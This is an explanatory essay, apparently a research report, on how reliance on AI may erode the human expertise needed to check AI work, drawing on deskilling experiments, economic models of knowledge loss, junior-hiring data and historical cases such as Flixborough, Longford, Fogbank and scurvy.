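Randomised experiments can establish cause and effect more firmly, but most have tested people who were still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to OpenAI's GPT-4 during mathematics practice (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it.

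Another group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints without revealing the answer. These students solved 127% more practice problems correctly than those who practised without AI, and did about as well on the test. The design of the tool can therefore prevent most of the harm, but the guided students still learned no more than those without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have greatly overestimated what both AI groups could do alone, and an employer who judges staff by the work they produce with AI could make the same mistake.

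In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested skills closer to those needed to check AI's work. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. A quiz then tested whether the developers understood the library and could read code and find errors in it. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. According to InfoQ (2026), most participants were junior engineers. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

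Developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may simply have been better at learning. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the experiment establishes that access to AI lowered the average score, but the comparison between styles of use is only descriptive.

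The largest of the recent studies, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), involved 1,222 people. They solved problems with or without OpenAI's GPT-5, and those using it then lost access without warning. In the first of three experiments, people who had used AI to solve fraction problems got 57% of the final problems right, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

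That gap was probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who had solved very few of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. In a second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before the practice session, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third, on reading comprehension, it was 76% against 89%. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could have been due to chance.

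A 15-minute session is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. The participants had missed some practice and may have become less willing to make an effort, especially as the researchers did not pay them for correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This experiment was also short, and it used a simulated assistant.

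Some experiments have found no harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and afterwards showed neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. The result seems to depend on the task and on how people use the AI. They can still get the practice that builds the skill if they use the AI to understand the problem, but they may not if it gives them the answer.

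### From classrooms and cockpits to chemistry and immunology

None of these studies tested working immunologists, chemists or plant operators who use AI. They show that unused skills fade and that AI can interfere with learning. The claim that AI makes experienced specialists in these two fields worse at checking its work is an inference from studies of other people doing other tasks.

There is also a gap in the data researchers collect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies mostly involve students and novices, while records of AI use at work mostly cover skilled people but do not show who is learning what. A company may know how often its chemists consult an AI but not know whether they could still do the work without it.

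The inference is strongest for plant operators because, like pilots, they supervise equipment that usually works and may have only minutes to respond when it fails. Bainbridge also developed her argument with such operators in mind. If the operators at Yokkaichi follow the same pattern as the pilots, they could probably still move the valves competently but might struggle to work out why the column was behaving strangely. However, they have years of manual experience and still work with the rest of the plant, so they may keep more of their skill than people who learned a task in a laboratory and then stopped.

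An immunologist who has forgotten how to interpret an assay can usually spend a day reading about it or ask a colleague, so some of the decline that researchers measure in quick tests would do little harm. But people look something up only if they realise there is a question to answer. In the TGN1412 trial, a specialist would have had to wonder whether monkeys' immune cells differed from people's in a way that mattered. A reviewer who reads only AI summaries could lose the habit of asking such questions without noticing, because any harm to patients would appear only later.

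The experiments on learners apply most directly to junior staff in both fields. A new chemist who lets an AI write every hazard study is in much the same position as the developers who let it write their code. The chemist's disadvantage could be larger because it would build up over years, or smaller because chemists have to complete a degree and work with colleagues who can correct them. An employer could test this by asking new staff to find errors deliberately placed in a hazard study, without using AI.

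## How the supply of new experts can dry up

A profession can lose its experts even if they keep all their skills, because they eventually retire. Their knowledge survives only if enough younger people have learned the work by then. Becoming an expert in immunology or industrial chemistry takes years of practice after a degree, so the number of junior staff employers hire today affects how many people will be able to check a vaccine or a reactor design in the 2040s.

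### Why employers may stop training juniors

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture, where each herder profits from adding another cow but all the herders share the damage to the grass. An employer that gives a junior's work to AI likewise keeps the whole saving, but the loss is shared by every organisation that might later have hired or consulted that junior as an expert. The employer can still recruit experienced people whom other organisations trained.

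A hypothetical company spends $200,000 to train a junior chemist, who will then be worth $500,000 to whichever company employs them. The chemist has only a 30% chance of staying, so the company expects a return of $150,000, which doesn't cover the cost. If the junior also does $100,000 of useful work while learning, the company expects to come out $50,000 ahead. But if AI can do that work for almost nothing, the company expects to lose $50,000 by training the junior, even though the industry as a whole would still gain $300,000.

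Economists have long known that companies have too little reason to teach skills that employees can take to a competitor. Lovett argues that professions renewed themselves anyway because employers needed juniors to do junior work. Nobody had to plan the supply of experts, so few professions have anyone in charge of it.

Juniors may also keep their jobs but let AI do the thinking that would have taught them the profession. Fewer of them would then become experts, but employment figures might not show the decline.

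Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a prediction, not an observation, and considers most professions healthy today. The prediction assumes that AI will keep needing human oversight. There are also reasons to expect a milder outcome. Some companies do pay for transferable training, for example when they have few competitors for staff, and communities have often managed shared pastures and fisheries well by agreeing on rules. Lovett expects expertise to erode more slowly in medicine and engineering than in software or finance, because regulators require supervised practice and failures are dangerous and highly visible. But some failures are less visible than the heparin and TGN1412 cases, and harm that emerged more slowly would create much less pressure to keep experts.

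### A shortage that takes ten years to appear

Suppose a field has 9,000 experts. Training takes 10 years, and each expert then works for 30 years. Every year 300 people start training, 300 finish and 300 retire. The number of experts at any time is therefore the number of people who began training between 10 and 40 years earlier.

In year 0, employers halve their yearly intake of trainees to 150. The number of experts stays the same for ten years, because the people finishing their training started before the cut. After that, 150 people qualify each year while 300 retire.

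| Year | Experts if intake stays halved | Experts if intake recovers in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 20 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 4,500 | 7,500 |
| 60 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

If employers restore the intake in year 20, the number of experts still falls for another ten years, because the new trainees are not ready until year 30. The number then stays at 6,000 for a decade, and the field does not return to full strength until year 60.

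Some of the usual signs of a healthy workforce would improve during the decline. In year 30, experts would have an average of 17.5 years of experience, up from 15 at the start, because there would be fewer recent recruits. A manager looking at that figure might conclude that the staff was stronger than ever, although half of them would retire within ten years.

A shortage should raise experts' pay and give employers a reason to train more people, which is a good reason to doubt that a field would simply run out of experts. But in the example, nothing would push pay up before year 10, and employers who responded at once would still wait until year 20 for the first new experts. Companies that tracked the number of trainees could react much sooner.

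The number of experts a field needs depends on how much work requires checking. If AI does half the work reliably, a smaller field of 4,500 experts might have plenty of time to check it. But AI may also increase the amount of work that needs checking. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that reviewing a growing volume of AI research will require more human experts. If the volume tripled while the number of experts halved, each expert would have six times as much to review.

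### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

The example takes the number of trainees as given. Two economic models offer possible explanations for why people might learn less, or learn from worse teachers, once AI is good at the work.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor treating an unusual reaction to an antibody needs to know both how immune reactions work in general and the facts about this patient. Working out the case helps the patient and adds a little to what other doctors know. In their model, AI gives good advice about the particular case, so each person gets a better decision while making less effort to learn. Because people put less effort into learning, the community's shared knowledge grows more slowly.

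Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the model to a short equation:

*G*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*G*ₜ + *λe*

*G* is the stock of general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, *δ* is the share that is lost or goes out of date each period, *e* is people's average effort to learn, and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock. If effort stays constant, knowledge settles at *λe*/*δ*.

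But effort does not stay constant, because learning about a case is less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. Suppose *λ* and *δ* are both 0.1, so knowledge settles at the same value as effort. Suppose also that people make an effort of 0.9 while general knowledge is above 0.5, but only 0.2 once it falls below that. If AI lowers the usual effort from 0.9 to 0.6, knowledge settles at 0.6, still above 0.5. If AI lowers it to 0.45 instead, knowledge eventually falls below 0.5. Effort then drops to 0.2, and knowledge falls to the same level.

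These numbers are only an illustration, but the full model has the same kind of tipping point. If AI is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort in response, general knowledge eventually disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

The model's result depends heavily on how much people cut their effort as AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this for the model. They also note that people may put the time they save into harder problems, which could add to general knowledge. The best-known evidence for the model is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be learning less from one another, or they may have moved their discussions to places researchers cannot see.

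Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension of the model, where AI-generated data preserves some knowledge but does not prevent a decline unless it is a perfect substitute for human learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for leaving out overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results about stability. The omission matters for immunology and chemistry, where senior people teach junior ones for decades.

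A complete collapse of knowledge is unlikely in either field. In professions with mandatory training, AI erodes knowledge without eliminating it, according to *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model by MIT's Stone Center, which also published the model. A recommendation based on the model, to limit the accuracy of AI advice so that people keep learning, also suits these fields badly, because a deliberately worse prediction of a drug's toxicity could injure someone.

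### Learning from a worse teacher

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) includes the generations that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out. Everyone in this model spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Novices do routine work for an expert and pick up that expert's tacit knowledge, so a novice with a brilliant mentor becomes a brilliant expert. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skill, so they can pay for a good mentor only by working.

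Automation makes novices' work less valuable to the experts who train them. When a machine takes over some of the routine work, each leading expert needs fewer novices, and the other novices learn from less skilled people. Output rises immediately, but the best methods spread more slowly. In the basic model, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of *n*^*θ*, where *n* is the number of novices each expert trains and *θ* is larger when a few experts are far better than the rest. If *θ* is 0.5 and *n* falls from 1.7 to 1.5, growth per generation drops from about 30% to 22%.

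The supply of new experts can dry up even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. The chemical industry might employ as many young engineers as before, but with more of them at companies where nobody can teach them to recognise a dangerous design.

In Ide's model, automation can also help. If it saves experts a lot of supervision time, they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. If it removes only tasks that novices learn nothing from, it does not harm their training. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of junior positions better than experts taking on more novices, but acknowledges that researchers have not yet tracked where the affected juniors go.

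In this model, knowledge grows more slowly but does not shrink. Slower growth is enough to support the argument about catastrophic risk only if the systems people have to check become more complicated faster than experts improve.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most closely watched evidence on junior hiring comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it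 would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. This pattern would lead to a delayed shortage of experts, because today's senior staff stay while fewer people start learning to replace them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where AI mostly supports workers.

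Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised paper, that estimates adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation.

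Later studies have produced mixed results. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites declines among young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden. It also cites research in which the effect becomes much weaker after accounting for remote work, and other studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring since chatbots appeared. In France, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), employers hired fewer young people into highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer of their contracts. The Swedish decline may have another explanation, since employment law there protects staff with longer service and may lead firms to cut back on junior staff whatever the cause.

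Job advertisements show a similar pattern to the payroll data but don't establish the cause. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that in May 2026, American advertisements for entry-level jobs were 7.5% lower than a year earlier, while those for senior jobs were 14.7% higher. Newcomers also competed with experienced people, since 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs had worked for at least ten years. But the paper notes that the European Central Bank and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a slower economy and to skills that don't match the available jobs.

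Young workers probably face a weaker job market in the occupations whose work AI can do most easily, and AI may be part of the reason. But these studies cover broad groups of occupations and do not show that chemical companies or immunology laboratories have stopped training people.

### Chemical engineers, plant operators and immunologists

Official projections show little sign of a collapse in demand for people in industrial chemistry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chemical Engineers* lists 21,600 chemical engineering jobs in the United States in 2024 and projects 22,100 in 2034, a rise of 3%. Arizona State University's careers page, *Chemical Engineers*, gives a newer projection of 5.4% growth from 2025 to 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 7% growth for chemists and materials scientists over the same ten years.

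An occupation can need many replacements even when its total number of jobs barely changes. The bureau expects about 1,100 openings a year for chemical engineers, or 11,000 over the decade, while the total number of jobs grows by only about 600. The other 10,400 or so openings, equal to almost half of the 2024 workforce, would come from people retiring or moving to other occupations. Only 28% of chemical engineers, or about 6,000 people, work in chemical manufacturing, and far fewer will understand any particular process.

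Plant operators turn over even faster. *Chemical Equipment Operators and Tenders*, a web page that republishes the bureau's figures, lists about 127,000 jobs and 14,400 openings a year. Over ten years, that is more openings than there are jobs today. Some operators will stay for decades while other jobs change hands several times. Still, the figures suggest that within ten or fifteen years of installing an AI controller, a plant could have few operators who ever ran the unit without it.

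Lovett's expectation that regulation will protect engineering is only partly right for these workers. In the United States, engineers need several years of relevant experience to get the licence that lets them sign off on projects, which gives companies a reason to keep some junior posts. But a new chemical engineer can start work without a licence, and a licence based on years of experience does little to show whether the engineer spent those years solving problems or approving an AI's solutions.

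Research immunologists are harder to count because official American job statistics combine them with other medical scientists. Immunology could lose most of its specialists in, say, how T cells respond to antibodies without the total visibly changing. Recruitment at the FDA's drug centre nearly stopped in the summer of 2025, but that followed government cuts.

Funding cuts can also shrink the next generation of experts. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) describes young American astrophysicists who face sharp cuts to science funding and threats to foreign students' visas, along with competition from AI. Demand for experts can fall too: the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that cheaper foreign chemicals could reduce the need for chemical engineers in the United States. A country that closes its chemical plants will lose the people who know how to run them, whether or not anyone uses AI.

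Different causes of a fall in junior hiring should produce different employment patterns. If demand falls, companies will usually cut senior as well as junior posts. If AI replaces trainees, companies should hire fewer juniors but keep or add senior staff, with the largest drop in junior hiring for tasks that AI does best. A wave of retirements creates vacancies, and leaving them empty is a separate decision by employers.

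Comparing companies that use AI with companies that do not may still mislead. A researcher who found fewer experts at plants with AI could easily conclude that AI had driven them out, even if those plants, like the one at Yokkaichi, had welcomed AI partly because experts were retiring. A better study would record how many trainees each plant had before it adopted AI and what those trainees could do several years later.

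### Learning to oversee AI scientists

Even if laboratories keep hiring young scientists, their work may no longer teach them to judge an AI's results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that junior scientists acquire judgement partly through tasks that look routine, such as preparing samples, inspecting data and drafting papers. An immunologist who has prepared hundreds of antibody samples knows what a clumped one looks like, but someone who has only read an AI's report on them may not think to ask whether any had clumped.

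Early-career geoscientists make a similar case in the open letter *The Human Guarantee* (2026). They fear that researchers will produce documents they lack the knowledge to question or defend. But they also think that automation could free time for mentoring and harder scientific work, so the outcome depends largely on how laboratories use that time.

Astrophysicists have argued about this especially openly. Sokol recounts a talk at New York University in September 2025 in which a guest speaker ran an AI system that produced whole research papers. The speaker told the audience, mostly graduate students, that graduate students were no longer necessary. David Hogg, a physicist at the university, responded that a student's project is partly meant to turn the student into a scientist. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a researcher at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, warned that if young people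 never build their own skills, in 50 years "nobody will know how to do anything". His colleague Cecilia Garraffo disagreed with holding back better tools so that people can enjoy making discoveries themselves. Her objection is stronger in medicine, where people may die if a discovery takes longer.

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of training. It argues that graduate students in particle physics spend so much time writing software that it distracts them from physics. If AI wrote the code, they could start earlier on the skills senior scientists use, such as asking good questions and deciding whether a result is trustworthy. The proposal is untested, but it is reasonable for tasks that teach little about the subject. A chemist probably loses nothing by letting AI format a hazard study, but the proposal doesn't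 suit working out what will happen if the reactor's cooling fails, because the study exists to record that judgement.

It is hard to know in advance which tasks teach something. Few people would have guessed that handling samples or reading raw measurements was important training until they met a colleague who had never done it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students keep running experiments by hand and reproducing known results, even when a model has already predicted the outcome correctly, much as schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. This lab work takes time and materials, and an employer under pressure would have the same incentive to leave it to others as Lovett describes.

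AI teachers might shorten the training. In the example with 9,000 experts, suppose that people who start in year 20 need five years instead of ten. The decline would then end in year 25 with 6,750 experts, rather than in year 30 with 6,000. Shorter training would not help if employers offered no junior jobs, and the evidence so far gives little reason to count on AI to shorten it. In the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did no better on the later test than students without AI.

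Trainees also spend some of the ten years waiting. A process chemist may work for years before seeing a dangerous fault, and an immunologist may not learn for a long time whether a drug that looked safe caused a slow injury. An AI teacher cannot make those outcomes arrive sooner, but it could take a trainee through hundreds of old cases with known outcomes. In each case, it could ask what the trainee would have tested, then reveal what went wrong.

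## How lost knowledge stays hidden until something fails: earlier cases

An organisation that stops training experts may not find out what it has lost until it needs them. This happened at a British chemical works in 1974, at an Australian gas plant in 1998 and in the US nuclear weapons programme in the 2000s. Something similar happened with a cure for scurvy in the nineteenth century. None involved AI, but these cases give some idea of how long a loss of knowledge can go unnoticed and how hard the knowledge is to recover. They became well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often losing knowledge does harm.

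### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in eastern England, made a raw material for nylon. In one stage, cyclohexane, a liquid about as dangerous as petrol, flowed through six reactors at 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure. The reactors were joined by short pipes fitted with *bellows*, folded metal sleeves that let a pipe expand. Engineers understood these joints well. A British Standard covered how to support and test such pipes, and the manufacturer warned in its guide, with diagrams, against putting two bellows out of line in the same pipe without proper support.

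The works engineer at Nypro's Flixborough plant, a chartered mechanical engineer, left early in 1974, and the company had not replaced him by June. According to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official inquiry, nobody left on the site had the qualifications and authority to deal with a complex or unfamiliar mechanical problem. A man with electrical qualifications coordinated the engineers, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers with no mechanical training. The company knew about this weakness and told staff they could call an engineer from the National Coal Board, which owned part of the business.

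On the evening of 27 March, staff found cyclohexane leaking from a crack in the fifth reactor. At a meeting the next morning, they decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, which they regarded as a routine plumbing job. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The pipe also needed two bends because its ends had to be at different heights. The only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor.

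Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind could withstand the pressure. They did not calculate the force on the bellows, which takes one line:

thrust = pressure × area

At a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre, the reactor's contents push on a circle 28 inches (71 cm) across with a force of about 35 tonnes. The bellows were wider than this at their folds, and the inquiry put the thrust at 38 tonnes. The ends of the pipe were at different heights, so the forces on them did not line up and tended to turn the pipe and push the bellows sideways. Bellows are not designed to withstand a sideways push. The inquiry called this "in essence a simple engineering problem".

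The pipe went into service on 1 April and gave no trouble for two months. Many people glanced at it, and one saw it lift slightly off its supports, but nobody realised anything was wrong. Before the restart, staff had tested the pipe for leaks but not for strength. The British Standard called for a test at a higher pressure. The inquiry concluded that this test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and prevented the disaster.

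On Saturday 1 June, while staff were restarting the plant after a repair, the pipe burst. The escaping vapour exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses. It would have killed many more on an ordinary working day. Some highly qualified experts argued that a smaller pipe had failed first, but the inquiry found that their explanation required too many unlikely events in a row.

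The missing knowledge was easy to recover, since it was in the manufacturer's guide and the engineer from the Coal Board was available by phone, but nobody realised they needed to ask him anything. The inquiry concluded that a qualified works engineer would have kept the plant shut until someone had explained the crack. It also thought, but was not certain, that staff would have used the extra time to notice at least some of the problems with the pipe.

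The vacancy was one of several causes. Everyone at the meeting wanted to resume production quickly, and only one engineer was seriously worried about restarting without knowing why the reactor had cracked. That engineer, who was overworked, sketched a proper support for the pipe, but nobody built it and he did not insist. The inquiry recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant, and that engineers learn the basics of branches other than their own. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Mundy treats the disaster as a failure of what engineers now call *management of change*, an idea that was not widely appreciated in 1974.

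### Longford, 1998

Steel can become brittle when it gets very cold. At Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, a flow of warm oil kept parts of the equipment from getting that cold. On 25 September 1998, the pumps that circulated the oil stopped, and staff did not manage to restart them promptly. A heat exchanger became so cold that it turned brittle. Restoring the flow was the obvious way to get back to normal, but by then it was dangerous, and the exchanger broke when warm oil reached it again.

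Esso moved its engineers from the Longford plant to Melbourne in 1992 and made operators responsible for more of the troubleshooting over the next five years, according to Clarke's *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (2000). The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, notes that after the move operators found it harder to get expert help and the engineers understood less about how the plant ran. Operators could still phone Melbourne, but an engineer who rarely sees a plant is less likely to ask about a critical reading.

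Some of the knowledge may never have reached the operators. *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999), an article in a left-wing weekly, reports the testimony of a control-room operator with 17 years at Esso, who said nobody had told him to read the operating manuals or taught him the lowest safe temperatures for the equipment. As with the co-pilots of Air France 447, this is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. Esso had not done a detailed hazard study of this part of the plant either. An internal report by its parent company, Exxon, found that such a study might have identified the danger from cold liquids, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999).

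The plant kept producing gas for six years after the engineers left. This could easily have reassured managers, but it was weak evidence that the plant did not need the engineers on site, because their knowledge mattered only in a rare emergency. If an upset like this one happens once every ten years on average, a plant has about a 55% chance of getting through six years without one.

The Longford explosion killed two workers and injured eight. It also cut off natural gas to homes and industry for 9 to 19 days, according to Kenney, Boult and Pitblado in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that this affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion. Most of those affected were far from the fire, because Victoria relied heavily on one site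 for its gas.

A royal commission blamed Esso for failing to give operators and supervisors the knowledge they needed. It also found that moving the engineers had reduced the amount and quality of supervision, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. It was more cautious about why Esso had made these changes. A passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999) concludes that, to the extent that Esso made them to control costs, its practices "may have been a contributing factor". The site's writers thought this was too lenient, since Esso had cut 16% of its workforce and half its maintenance jobs between 1992 and 1998. The evidence that missing knowledge led to the explosion is therefore stronger than the evidence that the engineers would have prevented it if they had stayed.

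Victoria had its gas back within three weeks, but making the system safer took longer. According to BTW Media, the state later required its most hazardous plants to produce a *safety case*, a documented argument that their dangers are under control. The state also strengthened its backup supplies through storage, alternative contracts and connections to other gas networks.

### Fogbank

In the 1980s, a factory in Tennessee made a classified material code-named Fogbank for the W76, a nuclear warhead that submarines carry. The production buildings closed in the 1990s, and workers later dismantled all of them except a small pilot plant. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

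For years this had no visible effect, because the existing warheads stayed in service and nobody needed more Fogbank. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US stockpile, began a programme to refurbish the W76. It recognised at once that it had lost the knowledge and listed Fogbank among the programme's biggest risks, but it did not know which part of the missing knowledge would matter most.

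The agency was also too confident that it could make Fogbank again. It considered developing a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before. Yet after an earlier refurbishment, it had warned that past success in making something is often a poor guide to whether it can be made again. The agency planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. It had also cut back experiments at the pilot plant to pay for other programmes.

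In March 2007, staff discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished a year late. The episode cost $69 million. About a third paid for fixing production, another third for developing a substitute, and the rest for keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay. The total was less than 3% of the programme's estimated cost that year.

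The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret* summarises a 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory article that explains the cause. Staff had rebuilt the process from historical records, and the new material came out purer than the old, but an impurity in the original turned out to be essential. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would not have contained a warning.

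Production had succeeded by spring 2008, about a year after the bad batches and eight years after the decision to restart, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the pro-disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, takes the recovery as evidence that the problem had been overstated. The group says people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when the agency only needed to give production some emphasis.

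The group is right that the knowledge could be recovered, at least by a government that could assign several laboratories to the problem. The programme had lost the ability to make the material, but its staff could still recognise and reject bad batches, so the damage was limited to money and delay.

### Scurvy

Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, loosens the teeth, opens sores, and kills people who go untreated. *Scurvy*, a German history of the disease, describes how the naval doctor James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs in 1747 and gave each pair a different remedy. His experiments showed that citrus fruit worked. Late in the century, the Royal Navy began to issue lemon and lime juice, and cases fell sharply.

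But nobody knew why the juice worked. In 1800, Trotter reported in a medical journal, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid and that they were as powerful as fresh fruit. Trotter was an experienced naval physician, but he had picked the wrong ingredient. Citric acid makes lemons sour but doesn't prevent scurvy.

Over the following decades the remedy grew weaker. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) explains that boiling and other methods of storing and preserving lime juice often destroyed much of its vitamin C. The juice would still have tasted sour, much as contaminated heparin still slowed clotting.

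Sailors did not notice the change because steamships had shortened many voyages and diets had improved. Suppose scurvy appears after ten weeks without vitamin C. On a 16-week voyage under sail, a crew would fall ill if its juice was worthless. If a steamship made the same journey in five weeks, the crew would arrive healthy whether or not the juice worked. The navy could therefore issue worthless juice for years with no sign that anything was wrong.

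Polar expeditions still lasted long enough to expose the problem. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, recounts that the crews of the Arctic expedition ships *Alert* and *Discovery* suffered badly from scurvy although everyone took lime juice daily. Their juice had lost its strength, but some researchers began to doubt that lime juice had ever worked, and the article asks whether the ration was "a mere fetich".

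Frederick Jackson, a polar explorer, and Vaughan Harley, a doctor, thought tainted meat caused scurvy. They fed one group of monkeys meat from freshly opened tins and another group meat that had been left open for days and smelled sour. Only the monkeys that ate the sour meat appeared to get scurvy. A further group ate sour meat with an apple or a banana every day and got a milder form of the disease. In hindsight, the fruit's effect was a valuable clue, but the researchers took the experiment as support for their theory.

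Doctors had also noticed scurvy in babies who drank sterilised milk, and some suspected that heating destroyed something useful in it. The explorer Fridtjof Nansen and a companion had spent months eating only fresh walrus and bear meat without getting scurvy. Fresh meat contains some vitamin C, but their experience also fitted the theory that decayed food caused scurvy. The article did at least warn that two or three dozen experiments could not settle the question.

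Experts shared this confusion. Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, chaired the first meetings of the committee that planned the diet for Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901. Its members worried about poisons in preserved meat, and on advice from Lister and Nansen they ruled out salt meat as too dangerous. They had inherited a remedy for scurvy but did not know why it worked. Chemists identified vitamin C only in the early 1930s, about 185 years after Lind's trial.

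As with heparin, a long record of success did not protect people once the product changed. When suppliers changed how they prepared lime juice, nobody could tell that the change mattered, because nobody knew which ingredient prevented scurvy. An AI-designed vaccine that people trusted only because of its trial results could be vulnerable in the same way if its manufacturer later changed how it was made.

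### Losses that did little harm

People often lose skills, and most of these losses do not lead to disaster. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* points out that it is reasonable that nobody knows how to kill and skin a mastodon any more. That skill became useless, so a closer comparison with AI is a skill whose results people still need but now get from a machine, such as doing long calculations by hand or writing machine code.

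Many office workers and engineers once did long division on paper every day, and few could do it quickly now. This has caused little harm, partly because division is easy to check. In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the correct answer is about 1.33382. Anyone who suspected an error could multiply the chip's full answer by 3,145,727 and get a number 256 less than 4,195,835. They could also repeat the division on a different make of computer, which would be unlikely to have the same fault.

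Machine code is the list of basic instructions that a processor carries out. Early programmers wrote it themselves, but almost all programmers now write in more readable languages and use a program called a compiler to translate. If they suspect the compiler, they can compile the same program with a different one and compare the results. Chip designers, compiler writers and security researchers still read machine code in their work. The manufacturer's manual defines exactly what each instruction does, so a newcomer can learn most of the skill by reading.

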